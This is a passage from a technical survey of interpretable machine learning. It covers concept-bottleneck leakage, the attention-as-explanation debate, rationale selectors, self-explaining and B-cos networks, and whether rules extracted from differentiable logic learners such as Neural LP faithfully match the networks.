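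Sequential training can leak too, although it looked like a solution because g learns its concepts before the task is introduced. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. A sequential model still got 69% right, where guessing gives 50%. The estimated probability of a four depends on how much an image resembles a four, and the last stage can exploit those differences.

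A model can also predict accurately from meaningless concepts if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues made each concept by cutting the space of possible images in two at random and counting the concept as true for images on one side. With 100 such concepts, the model told odd digits from even ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task.

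In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third quantity and can only be guessed, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. Joint models exceeded 90% because their two concept variables also carried information about the third quantity.

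Havasi and colleagues then measured how often a model gets every concept right at once. Their joint bird model with λ at 0.01 identified the right species in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 attributes right in 0.1% of them. This is compatible with Koh and colleagues' 97% for individual attributes, because the model has 112 chances to be wrong on each photograph. But a user who checked the full list would almost always find a mistake.

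### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to use hard concepts, where the last stage accepts only 0 or 1 for each concept. Havasi and colleagues trained the last stage on the true concepts, so it could not learn that 0.9 stands for a cat. Their hard bird model was 79.5% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model, and got all the attributes right in 68.0% of photographs.

They traced part of the lost accuracy to the way g estimates each concept separately. If a blurred animal has either fur or scales, g may give each a probability of 0.5. Treating these as separate estimates implies a 25% chance that it has both. Their improved version predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier ones to predict the later ones. It reached 81.7% accuracy on species and 81.4% on complete attribute lists, and it kept improving as they supplied true concepts, while the soft sequential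 and joint models got worse. They report that training took about five times as long as for a soft model on birds and seven times as long on hospital records. Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 random concepts still gave 78% accuracy after rounding.

A side channel is meant to address a different problem, an incomplete list of concepts. It adds unnamed variables to the model to hold the missing information, so that the named variables don't have to carry it. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might also carry information about the named concepts, which would make corrections unreliable. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unnamed variable to their three-quantity model, it did not reliably capture the missing quantity, and the named variables still leaked.

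Havasi and colleagues had more success with a side channel of hard unnamed variables, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. It recovered the accuracy lost to the missing concepts, and corrections stayed as effective as in a model with the complete list, except on birds when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. But the named concepts then explain only part of the prediction. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that side channels have problems with interpretability and with keeping the extra information separate, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* classifies them as a form of leakage.

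Penalties discourage leakage during training. The simplest is a larger λ, but raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered the accuracy of Havasi and colleagues' soft bird model from 82.7% to 75.4% without improving its attribute predictions. Another penalty removes correlations between concept variables. After such training, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any of the variables, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. They recommend penalising mutual information instead, but only where the concepts are independent, unlike the colours of a bird's wing and tail. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, report that Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with randomly chosen units switched off, gives soft concepts without leaked information.

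A model can have low measured leakage and still not work as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the extra information about the answer that their estimated concepts carry compared with the true concepts. The basic design scored 0.052, and concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, scored 0.098. This fits the criticism in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to amplify leakage. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which gives up nativeness. The scores come from a single training run per design.

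### Who writes the list

Labelling every training image with 112 attributes is expensive, so later researchers automated it. In one approach, a language model writes the list of concepts, and an image model that can match pictures with text judges which ones are present. This made it possible to build concept bottlenecks for ImageNet. But the language model writes its list without seeing the data, and *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that the image model may be unable to distinguish the proposed concepts. The lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

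In March 2026, MIT News announced a method that extracts the concepts from a trained network. Drawing on that report, the Vietnamese site VietNamNet wrote that the method limits each prediction to five concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the reports, sets a looser limit. Its authors are from MIT and Politecnico di Milano.

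1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of an existing image classifier. This is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a long learned list.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten pictures that strongly activate an item and ten that do not, and ask it to name the difference.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
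4. Train a new concept layer on these marks, followed by a last layer with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero.

The third step exists because a name is only a guess about what an item encodes. The 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost about $420, or about 16 cents each.

The "five" is an average. A concept's contribution to a class is its value times its weight. De Santis and colleagues count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total size of all contributions. If the contributions have sizes 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10 and the first four are enough. They tune the penalty until this count averages five over all images and classes, so a single prediction may need more, and the smaller contributions are still added to the class score. The table shows accuracy at that setting.

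| Model | Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | the original network | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | language model | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| LF-CBM | language model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | a general image-text model | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

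The new method loses 3 to 7 percentage points, much less than competing methods. The limit on contributions also matters for leakage. Suppose a network has two hidden numbers, a and b, and two arbitrary "concepts" measure a + b and a − b. A last layer that can use both concepts recovers a and b exactly, whatever the concepts are called. In the same way, a bottleneck with as many concepts as the network has hidden numbers can recover all of them, and earlier researchers had found that random words matched the accuracy of real concepts.

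De Santis and colleagues ran the random-word test on birds. With random words and only one or two concepts per prediction, the original VLG-CBM came close to the full network's accuracy. It had marked each concept only on images of the species that concept belonged to, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the species, which is why the table has a modified version. De Santis and colleagues' own method did better with real concepts than with random words when predictions used three to five concepts, but the advantage disappeared at about ten or more. Even at the strict setting, random words did far better than chance. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not eliminate leakage and that the step from image to concept is still a black box.

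### The completeness dilemma

These results suggest a general argument against concept bottlenecks for broad tasks:

1. For open-ended tasks, nobody has a complete list of the concepts that matter.
2. With an incomplete list, a model either loses accuracy or needs a channel without names, whether its designers add one or it forms through leakage.
3. A channel without names is opaque.
4. So a concept bottleneck for an open-ended task is either less accurate than an ordinary network or partly opaque.

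Complete lists of concepts exist for some tasks. Margeloiu and colleagues predicted the knee grade from the ten true concepts with an error of only 0.16, because doctors use those concepts to assign the grade. Havasi and colleagues measure completeness as the information that the concepts give about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together. For birds, this ratio reached 1 before they had used all the concept groups. But experts had already written the lists for these tasks. The next word of a text can depend on grammar, facts, tone and the writer's purpose, and no one has catalogued these. Extracting concepts from a network avoids the need to write a list, but 2,648 extracted concepts still left a gap of four points on ImageNet.

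An incomplete list of concepts doesn't always reduce accuracy, since some of what it leaves out may be misleading. Koh and colleagues placed each bird species against its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds in the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong, because attributes shared by many species are less connected to any one background. Havasi and colleagues showed, using an improved predictor, that some apparent losses come from poor estimates of the concepts. On ordinary test data, though, their hard models lost accuracy when given only some of the concepts, and the side channel restored it.

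The strongest objection is that an unnamed channel need not be wholly opaque. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score estimates how much a model depends on its side channel, and a user who needs a full explanation can make predictions without that channel. Researchers can also inspect the unnamed variables and add any they recognise to the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues' coverage condition also allows an unnamed remainder if its size is shown. But a small remainder can still decide a close case. If the named concepts give one answer a score of 3.0 and its rival 2.8, an unnamed contribution of 0.4 to the rival changes the outcome, although it is only an eighth of the rival's final score.

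## Showing which inputs counted: attention, selected text and self-explaining networks

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, and nobody has a complete list for open-ended tasks such as reading text. Other designs need no list because they explain an answer by marking parts of the input. The explanation is a weight on each word, a short excerpt, or a map of the pixels that produced the answer.

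### How attention weights are computed

In a text classifier with attention, an encoder first turns each word into a hidden state. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can carry information from every other word. The attention layer gives each hidden state a score s, then divides each word's e^s by the sum of e^s over all words to get weights that add up to 1. If the words "what a waste" have scores of 0, 0 and 2, the values of e^s are 1, 1 and 7.39, and the weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The model computes its answer from the weighted average of the hidden states.

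Many researchers read an attention weight, such as 0.79 on the word "waste", as a measure of the word's importance. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this were right, attention weights would agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights would change the answer.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures, the slope of the output with respect to each word and the change in the output when they deleted the word. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the τ between attention and slope averaged 0.37, so the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order. On telling hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was only about 0.1. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks.

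They then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else the same. For one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In the same review, weights found this way shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. The search succeeded for many texts in every data set. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the answer.

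Jain and Wallace suspect that different attention weights can give nearly the same prediction because the encoder mixes information from different words. For example, the three hidden states might each reflect the negative tone of the whole review, and the last layer might score them −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any weighted average of these scores lies between −4.7 and −4.5, so the predicted probability of a positive review is about 1% whatever the weights are.

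### What the attention dispute settled

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce all the alternatives. Their test fails validity, one of the five conditions, because the model was never trained with such weights. The average film review also has 179 words, so a search for alternatives can adjust 179 weights while keeping only one number, the prediction, steady.

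Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first one's. On film reviews, the copy was just as accurate, and its weights had moved more than half of the maximum possible distance. This confirmed that alternative weights exist, although they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They also found that making all the weights equal hardly reduced accuracy on two news data sets, so attention could not have explained much there.

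Their last test asked whether the weights carry information that another model can use. They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and combined its outputs using fixed weights that it had not learned itself. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the copy's weights. The copy's weights also did much worse than the original's on two of the other three data sets, and equally well on the third.

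The two papers are compatible. A high weight doesn't prove that the model needed the word, since another model can give the same answers with different weights. But learned weights are not arbitrary and often point to words that matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation, but defend attention as a source of plausible ones.

How easily the attention weights can be replaced also depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the copying method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), shuffling the weights lowered a model's score on one data set by 14 points after ordinary training and by 66 points after training with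 an additional objective. The two 2019 papers tested networks with a single attention layer, so their measurements do not carry over to transformers. But transformers mix words in every layer, so there is the same reason to doubt that a position's weight belongs to the word at that position.

### Selecting words before predicting

A model can make certain which words it used by deleting the others. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The selector reads the whole text and decides which words to keep, and the predictor computes the answer from the kept words alone. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. The loss is

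prediction error + λ1 · (number of words kept) + λ2 · (number of switches between keeping and dropping).

Selecting words 2 to 5 of an eight-word text takes two switches between skipping and keeping words. Selecting words 2, 3, 4 and 7 also keeps four words but takes four switches, so the last term favours whole phrases.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of these came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. A model with attention reached 81%. For palate, the selector reached 80% and the attention model 65%. Researchers still build such models. For example, *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) applies one to sentiment analysis.

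In models that delete words before making a prediction, it seems beyond doubt that the explanation is part of the model's computation, because a deleted word cannot influence the predictor. Jain and Wallace themselves called such models a promising alternative to ordinary attention.

### An explanation that consists of a full stop

The guarantee covers only the predictor, but the selector processes the whole text. Suppose the selector classifies a beer review itself, then keeps a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it isn't. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive". It uses only the mark it receives, and swapping the full stop for a comma would reverse its answer. But the explanation for the rating is then a punctuation mark, which contains no information about the beer.

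This can even lower the loss. If λ1 and λ2 are both 0.01, keeping the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" adds 0.08 to the loss, for six words and two switches. Keeping only a full stop in the middle of the text adds 0.03. If both lead to the right answer, the full stop gives the lower loss.

So the text shown may not explain the rating, even when the rating is computed from that text alone. The reason for the rating is whatever made the selector keep a full stop, and that computation is as hard to read as any other network's. Concept leakage is similar, except that the answer is encoded in the exact value of a concept instead of the choice of a word.

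The punctuation code is an illustration from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), in which researchers at IBM and MIT also measured how much evidence selectors leave out. They did this by training another network to predict the label from the dropped words. In some models, they gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. The table shows the results for reviews of a beer's appearance, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

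| Selector | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from dropped words |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Keeps random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Knows the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Knows the predicted label, with the remedy below | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The predictor was almost as accurate with the words chosen by the selector that had access to the label as it was with the full text. But the words this selector dropped were more informative than the words left over after a random selection, so it must have signalled the label while leaving out most of the evidence. From a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it kept ". looks", "no" and "no".

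The remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the dropped words, and rewards the selector when that network fails. From the swamp-water review, the selector then kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". People who read only the dropped words guessed the sentiment correctly 58% of the time, compared with 64% for Lei and colleagues' design. The remedy only partly works, since a network can still predict the label from the dropped words with 73.6% accuracy. The selector could also still send the label in code, by keeping all the telling words and adding a full stop as a signal, and the predictor could ignore everything but the full stop.

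Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case with L2X, a method that also trains a selector and a predictor together. They let the selector keep only one pixel from each handwritten-digit image, and the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The images have 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so the position of the pixel can identify the digit. They also proved that if the inputs together fully determine the answer and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution under the training objective keeps at most one input per case.

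To detect such codes, they trained a separate evaluator on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so that the choice of pixels carried no information about the digit. Given only the single pixel L2X selected in each image, the evaluator got 11.4% right, about as good as guessing. This figure may be slightly too low, because the evaluator usually saw about 392 pixels in training and almost never just one. But a pixel that is either black or white can at best separate two digits out of ten, so accuracy based on its value alone could hardly be much above 20%.

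Their remedy, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on inputs with parts hidden at random, and only then trains the selector to work with it, so the predictor cannot learn a code. On digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate and scored 86.7% with the evaluator, while a network that saw all the pixels was 97.8% accurate. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method 2.29.

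Joint training also tends to hide inputs that decide which other inputs matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for troponin may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant scan, then leave troponin out of the explanation. In artificial data with one such deciding input, three jointly trained methods kept it in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did.

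### Weights that change with the input

A linear model explains a score as a sum of weights times inputs. Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, introduced, keep this form but let a network choose new weights for every input:

f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + ... + θk(x)·hk(x).

Each h is a concept, and each θ is its weight for this input. The sum alone explains little, because different weights can produce the same score. If the concepts have values 2 and 1 and the score is 7, the weights could be (3.5, 0), (0, 7) or (1, 5). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any deep network.

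They therefore add a stability penalty, ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)·J(x)‖, where ∇f holds the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs and J holds the slopes of the concepts. Suppose a network has one input, which is also its only concept, and sets θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the weight is 3, so a reader would expect raising x by 0.1 to raise the output by 0.3. But the output is x², which rises by 0.61, from 9 to 9.61. Its slope at x = 3 is 6, so the penalty is 3. If the weight were always 3, the penalty would be zero. The penalty pushes the weights to match how the output responds to small changes in the input, but only as strongly as its coefficient in the loss allows.

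The concepts can be raw inputs, features that experts define, or features that the network learns. Learned concepts are trained so that a second network can reconstruct the input from them, and the software illustrates each one with the training examples that activate it most. The reader has to guess from these few examples what a concept means. One concept for handwritten digits seemed to stand for diagonal strokes.

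The penalty restrains the weights but not the concepts, a gap that Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They altered the pixels of a handwritten 9 so that its concept values resembled those of a 2, while the weights barely changed and the model still answered "9". Across the test set, an altered image's concepts were typically closer to the concepts of some other digit than an ordinary image's concepts are to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit. They also attacked an early prototype network, whose weights are constant and therefore stable. The network still classified an altered 2 as a 2, although the closest prototype was a 0. They allowed fairly large changes to each pixel and tested only digits, so the attack may be harder on other data. They suggest training on altered images or adding a stability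 penalty for the concepts.

### One linear map for the whole network

B-cos networks apply the idea of input-dependent weights to every layer. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the usual weighted sum of a neuron with

|cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) · (w · x),

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Take an input of (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) and B = 2. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the neuron's output is 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8), which point the same way as the input, give 5. A neuron responds strongly only if its weights line up with the input, so training shapes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

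The output of 1.8 equals 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4, so for this input the neuron acts like a linear one with weights (0.6, 0). Each layer acts as a matrix that depends on its input, and multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix, W(x), for the whole network. Each class score is one row of W(x) times the pixels, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the score. Ordinary networks that replace negative values with zero also reduce to one linear map per input, plus a constant. The advantage of a B-cos network is that its map tends to look recognisably like the object.

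Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos versions of VGG, ResNet, InceptionNet and DenseNet, all standard image networks, perform about as well on ImageNet as the originals. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to vision transformers and changes the training task so that an object's features mainly count in favour of its own class. The developers made these comparisons themselves, against ordinary versions of the same architectures, and VGG and ResNet are more than a decade old. The results support the claim that the conversion reduces accuracy only slightly, but they don't show that a B-cos network could match the strongest image models of 2026.

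The map accounts for the whole score, so coverage is complete in such a network. But agreement fails if the reader takes the contributions as predictions about deleting pixels. In the example above, the second input has a weight of 0 and contributes nothing, yet setting it to 0 changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3.

The map also doesn't show how its own numbers were computed. Jethani and colleagues warn that when a model generates linear weights for each case, the weights can encode the answer, just as a selector's choices can. Their warning concerns explanation models, and a B-cos network's alignment pressure restricts what its weights can look like, but the layers still compute W(x) from the whole image. The map for a photograph of a dog may trace the dog's outline because the network has already recognised a dog, through steps the map doesn't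 show.

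## Networks that learn logical rules, and whether the extracted rules match the network

A logical rule is more informative than a list of important inputs because it also shows how the inputs combine. In the rule "fever and contact with a flu patient imply flu," neither fact is enough alone. Inductive logic programming is the field of learning general rules from examples. Its traditional programs search for rules that fit every example, so a single wrong label can make them reject the correct rule. Since about 2017, researchers have built neural networks that learn rules by gradual adjustment, which tolerates errors in the data. Readers of these rules need to know whether the network follows them.

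### Making logic trainable

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, lowers the loss by changing the parameters in small steps. Ordinary logic doesn't allow small steps, because a statement is either true or false and a rule is either in the program or not.

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, therefore let truth values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in their system, ∂ILP. For example, a rule might say that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. If "Ann is a parent of Ben" has a value of 0.9 and "Ben is a parent of Cal" has 0.8, the system multiplies them and gets 0.72 for "Ann is a grandparent of Cal". If another choice of Z gives 0.3, the system keeps the larger value. It applies the rules several times so that conclusions from one step can be used in the next. At each step, it combines a conclusion's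 old value x with its new value y as x + y − xy, so an old value of 0.5 and a new one of 0.72 give 0.86. If every value is 0 or 1, these operations are the same as ordinary "and" and "or".

Other soft versions of "and" also agree with logic at 0 and 1 but train less well. One takes the smaller of the two values. With 0.9 and 0.8, its result stays the same if the 0.9 rises or falls slightly, so training has no information about how to adjust that statement's value. With multiplication, a change in either value changes the result. When the task was to define even numbers through odd ones, all of Evans and Grefenstette's runs succeeded with multiplication, but only 44% did when the network took the smaller value.

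### Weighing every candidate rule

The user of ∂ILP supplies templates, which limit how many extra variables like Z a rule may have and which relations it may mention. The system generates every two-condition rule that fits the templates. It defines each new relation by two rules, so it gives every possible pair of these rules a weight and converts the weights into probabilities. Its conclusion is the average of the pairs' conclusions, weighted by probability. Training adjusts only the weights. Afterwards, Evans and Grefenstette print the rules whose probability exceeds 0.1, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

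From the numbers 0 to 10, the system learned this definition of "even":

- X is even if X is zero.
- X is even if some Y is even and P holds between Y and X.
- P holds between X and Y if Y is the successor of the successor of X.

The system invented the relation P, and the reader has to work out that it means "two more". Evans and Grefenstette concede that some solutions are harder to read. One program for "less than" builds a chain of consecutive numbers upwards from the smaller number, then checks whether the other number is on it.

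The learned rules contain no specific numbers, so they work for numbers of any size. With 10% of the labels wrong, the system still had almost no error on five of six tasks. Success depended on the random start. On 11 of 20 small tasks, every run found rules that worked on new data, but on the hardest, recognising multiples of three, only 10% of runs did. Evans and Grefenstette consider this a minor problem because they can run the system many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss.

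On data without errors, successful runs put all the probability on one pair of rules, so the printed program is exactly what the network computes. With wrong labels, the probability can spread out. If 20 pairs of entirely different rules each had a probability of 0.05, none would pass the cut-off and nothing would be printed, although all 20 pairs affected the answer.

Memory limits ∂ILP to small problems. With no extra variables, a rule template gives 8 candidate rules for one background relation, 30 for two and 710 for ten. The system assigns a weight to each pair of candidate rules, so a relation with two such templates needs 64, 900 or 504,100 weights. Memory also grows with roughly the cube of the number of objects. In one of Evans and Grefenstette's examples, with two relations, four objects and 464 pairs of rules, storing one kind of intermediate result takes about 184,000 numbers.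 With 100 objects, it would take 2.8 billion. Because of these memory demands, ∂ILP accepts only relations between at most two objects, which excludes a chess problem that an older program could solve.

Instead of using templates, *ANDRE* (2026) trains a network to learn whether to include, negate or leave out each possible condition. Additional loss terms push these choices towards clear decisions so that readable rules can be extracted. According to the paper, the method scales to large collections of facts and copes well with wrong labels.

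### Chains of relations in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link two things, such as "Uber has an office in New York" and "New York is a city in the USA". Knowledge graphs always have gaps, and learned rules can fill some of them. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, which learns rules that chain these links together. For example, a company has an office in a country if it has an office in some city and that city is in the country.

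Neural LP stores each relation as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each known fact. Multiplying the tables along a chain of relations counts the routes from one thing to another. Each chain has a confidence, and Neural LP scores a possible new fact by adding up the confidences of all the routes that lead to it.

One of the graphs Yang and colleagues used to test Neural LP has 237 relations, which can form 56,169 two-step chains. In its simplest form, the method learns a weight for each relation at each step, or 474 numbers, rather than a confidence for each chain. A chain's confidence is the product of its weights, so relations with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 form a chain with confidence 0.4. A small recurrent network produces the weights and chooses the chains' length. On a graph of medical concepts, Neural LP ranked the right answer among its top ten in 92% of cases, compared with 43.5%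 for an earlier rule learner. The rules don't mention particular companies or cities, so they also apply to new ones.

Learning weights step by step can make a network learn wrong rules alongside right ones, as *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) shows. Suppose two rules for "uncle" are right: a parent's brother, and an aunt's husband. To learn both, the network gives "brother" and "husband" a weight of 0.5 each at one step, and "parent" and "aunt" 0.5 each at the other. Every combination then has a confidence of 0.25, including "a parent's husband is an uncle", which makes fathers uncles. Sadeghian and colleagues proved that if a network learns two three-step rules with no relation in common, it must also learn at least two other rules with at least the confidence of the weaker one. DRUM adds up several separate sets of weights, so that one set can hold "a parent's brother"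 and another "an aunt's husband". With four sets, it predicted more accurately than Neural LP, by more than seven percent on some measures for the medical graph.

If a network uses a wrong rule about fathers, a list of extracted rules that includes it describes the network correctly and helps people find the mistake. Listing rules that the network doesn't follow is a different problem, because the list then describes the network incorrectly.

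### When the rules disagree with the network

Rule fidelity is the agreement between the extracted rules and the network's outputs, usually measured as a percentage on some data. Soundness and completeness are stricter properties, which must hold for every possible set of facts. Rules are sound if the network also produces every conclusion they produce, and complete if they produce every conclusion the network produces. Rules with both properties reproduce the network exactly, and logicians call them faithful.

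Suppose a network adds 0.4 to a score for A (fever) and 0.4 for B (contact with a flu patient), and outputs H (flu) if the score exceeds 0.5. An extraction procedure that keeps every input with a weight above 0.3 would produce the rules "A implies H" and "B implies H". Both are wrong, because the network outputs H only when A and B are both true. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 would produce no rules.

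| Case | Network's score | Network's answer | "A implies H", "B implies H" | No rules | "A and B imply H" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| A only | 0.4 | no | yes | no | no |
| B only | 0.4 | no | yes | no | no |
| Both | 0.8 | yes | yes | no | yes |

The two printed rules are complete but unsound. The empty list is sound, because it never concludes anything the network doesn't, but it is incomplete. It agrees with the network in three of the four cases, while the printed rules agree in only two. If flu is rare, the empty list may agree with the network 99% of the time without explaining a single diagnosis. The printed rules would agree with the network perfectly on records where fever and contact always occur together. A fidelity percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases it covers.

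Researchers use different cut-offs for printing rules from different systems. The settings that accompany *RuDaS* (2019), a collection of test data for rule learners, keep Neural LP's rules only above a rescaled value of 0.6, but keep all the rules of another system. Two readers using different cut-offs would see different explanations of the same network.

### What Neural LP's rules leave out

In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik examined Yang and colleagues' procedure for extracting rules from Neural LP. The procedure multiplies the weights along each chain and outputs the chains whose confidence exceeds a cut-off. They proved that the extracted rules are sound if this cut-off is at least as high as the threshold the network uses to draw conclusions, and can be unsound if it is lower.

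Completeness can't be guaranteed, because Neural LP adds up the scores from different routes. Suppose the network predicts that two people know each other if their score exceeds 0.75, and each common friend adds 0.5. The prediction then requires at least two common friends. The rules are written in Datalog, a standard language for if-then rules, and a Datalog rule can only check whether a matching friend exists. Even a rule that asks for two friends, Z1 and Z2, can be satisfied by one, because both variables can refer to the same person. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that no Datalog program reproduces such a network, so a better extraction procedure can't solve the problem.

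They also measured how much the sound rules leave out by training three-step networks on 12 benchmarks and comparing the number of facts the rules derived with the number the network predicted. On benchmarks from the graphs Freebase and NELL, the rules often derived less than 3% of the network's facts. On those from WordNet, a database of word meanings, they typically derived 5% to 30%. At a threshold of 0.5, the rules derived practically none on any benchmark. The network reaches its conclusions by adding up many weak routes, but the confidence of a single three-step rule is a product of seven numbers that are usually below 0.5. Since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, few rules exceed even a cut-off of 0.01 by themselves.

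Neural LP meets the nativeness condition, since the weights in its rules are the weights it computes with. It fails the coverage condition badly, and someone who reads only the printed list would not see that 97% is missing. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* warns that a lack of guarantees is especially problematic when people apply the rules in safety-critical settings or use them to show legal compliance.

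### Networks whose rules are provably right

Tena Cucala and colleagues changed the network to remove the mismatch. Their max-Neural-LP takes the largest value wherever Neural LP adds values, so the best single route determines the score. Having two common friends now gives a score of 0.5, the same as having one. When the network and the rules use the same cut-off, the extracted rules are always sound and complete.

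On the paper's benchmarks, the restricted version predicted missing facts about as accurately as Neural LP and took about as long to train. Both versions missed many facts, partly because the entities involved were more than three steps apart. Tasks that depend on combining evidence would be harder. If fever and contact are each worth 0.4, the restricted network uses only the largest value, 0.4, so it could never diagnose flu from the two together. It would need a single rule with both conditions, which it can't learn because fever and contact don't form a chain.

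Graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each thing in a graph and update it from its neighbours' lists, allow richer rules. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that each network of a restricted type gives the same results as one round of a Datalog program with inequalities. Inequalities let a rule require that two variables stand for different people, so the program can count common friends. The paper left extracting the rules in practice to future work. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) studies networks that add up only the k largest values from the neighbours. If the values are 5, 3, 3 and 1 and k is 2, the result is 8. Setting k to 1 gives the maximum, and removing the limit gives the ordinary sum.

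The important restriction is that these networks are monotonic, meaning that extra facts can add conclusions but never remove one. Datalog has this property, so any network that matches a Datalog program has it too. Such a network can't learn "prescribe penicillin unless the patient is allergic", because adding the allergy to the data would have to cancel the prescription. A designer can add "not allergic" as a separate fact, but someone must know in advance which exceptions matter. Established graph networks don't have this restriction, and the title of *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) gives the result for one of them. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the search for sound rules to networks that average the values of neighbouring nodes.

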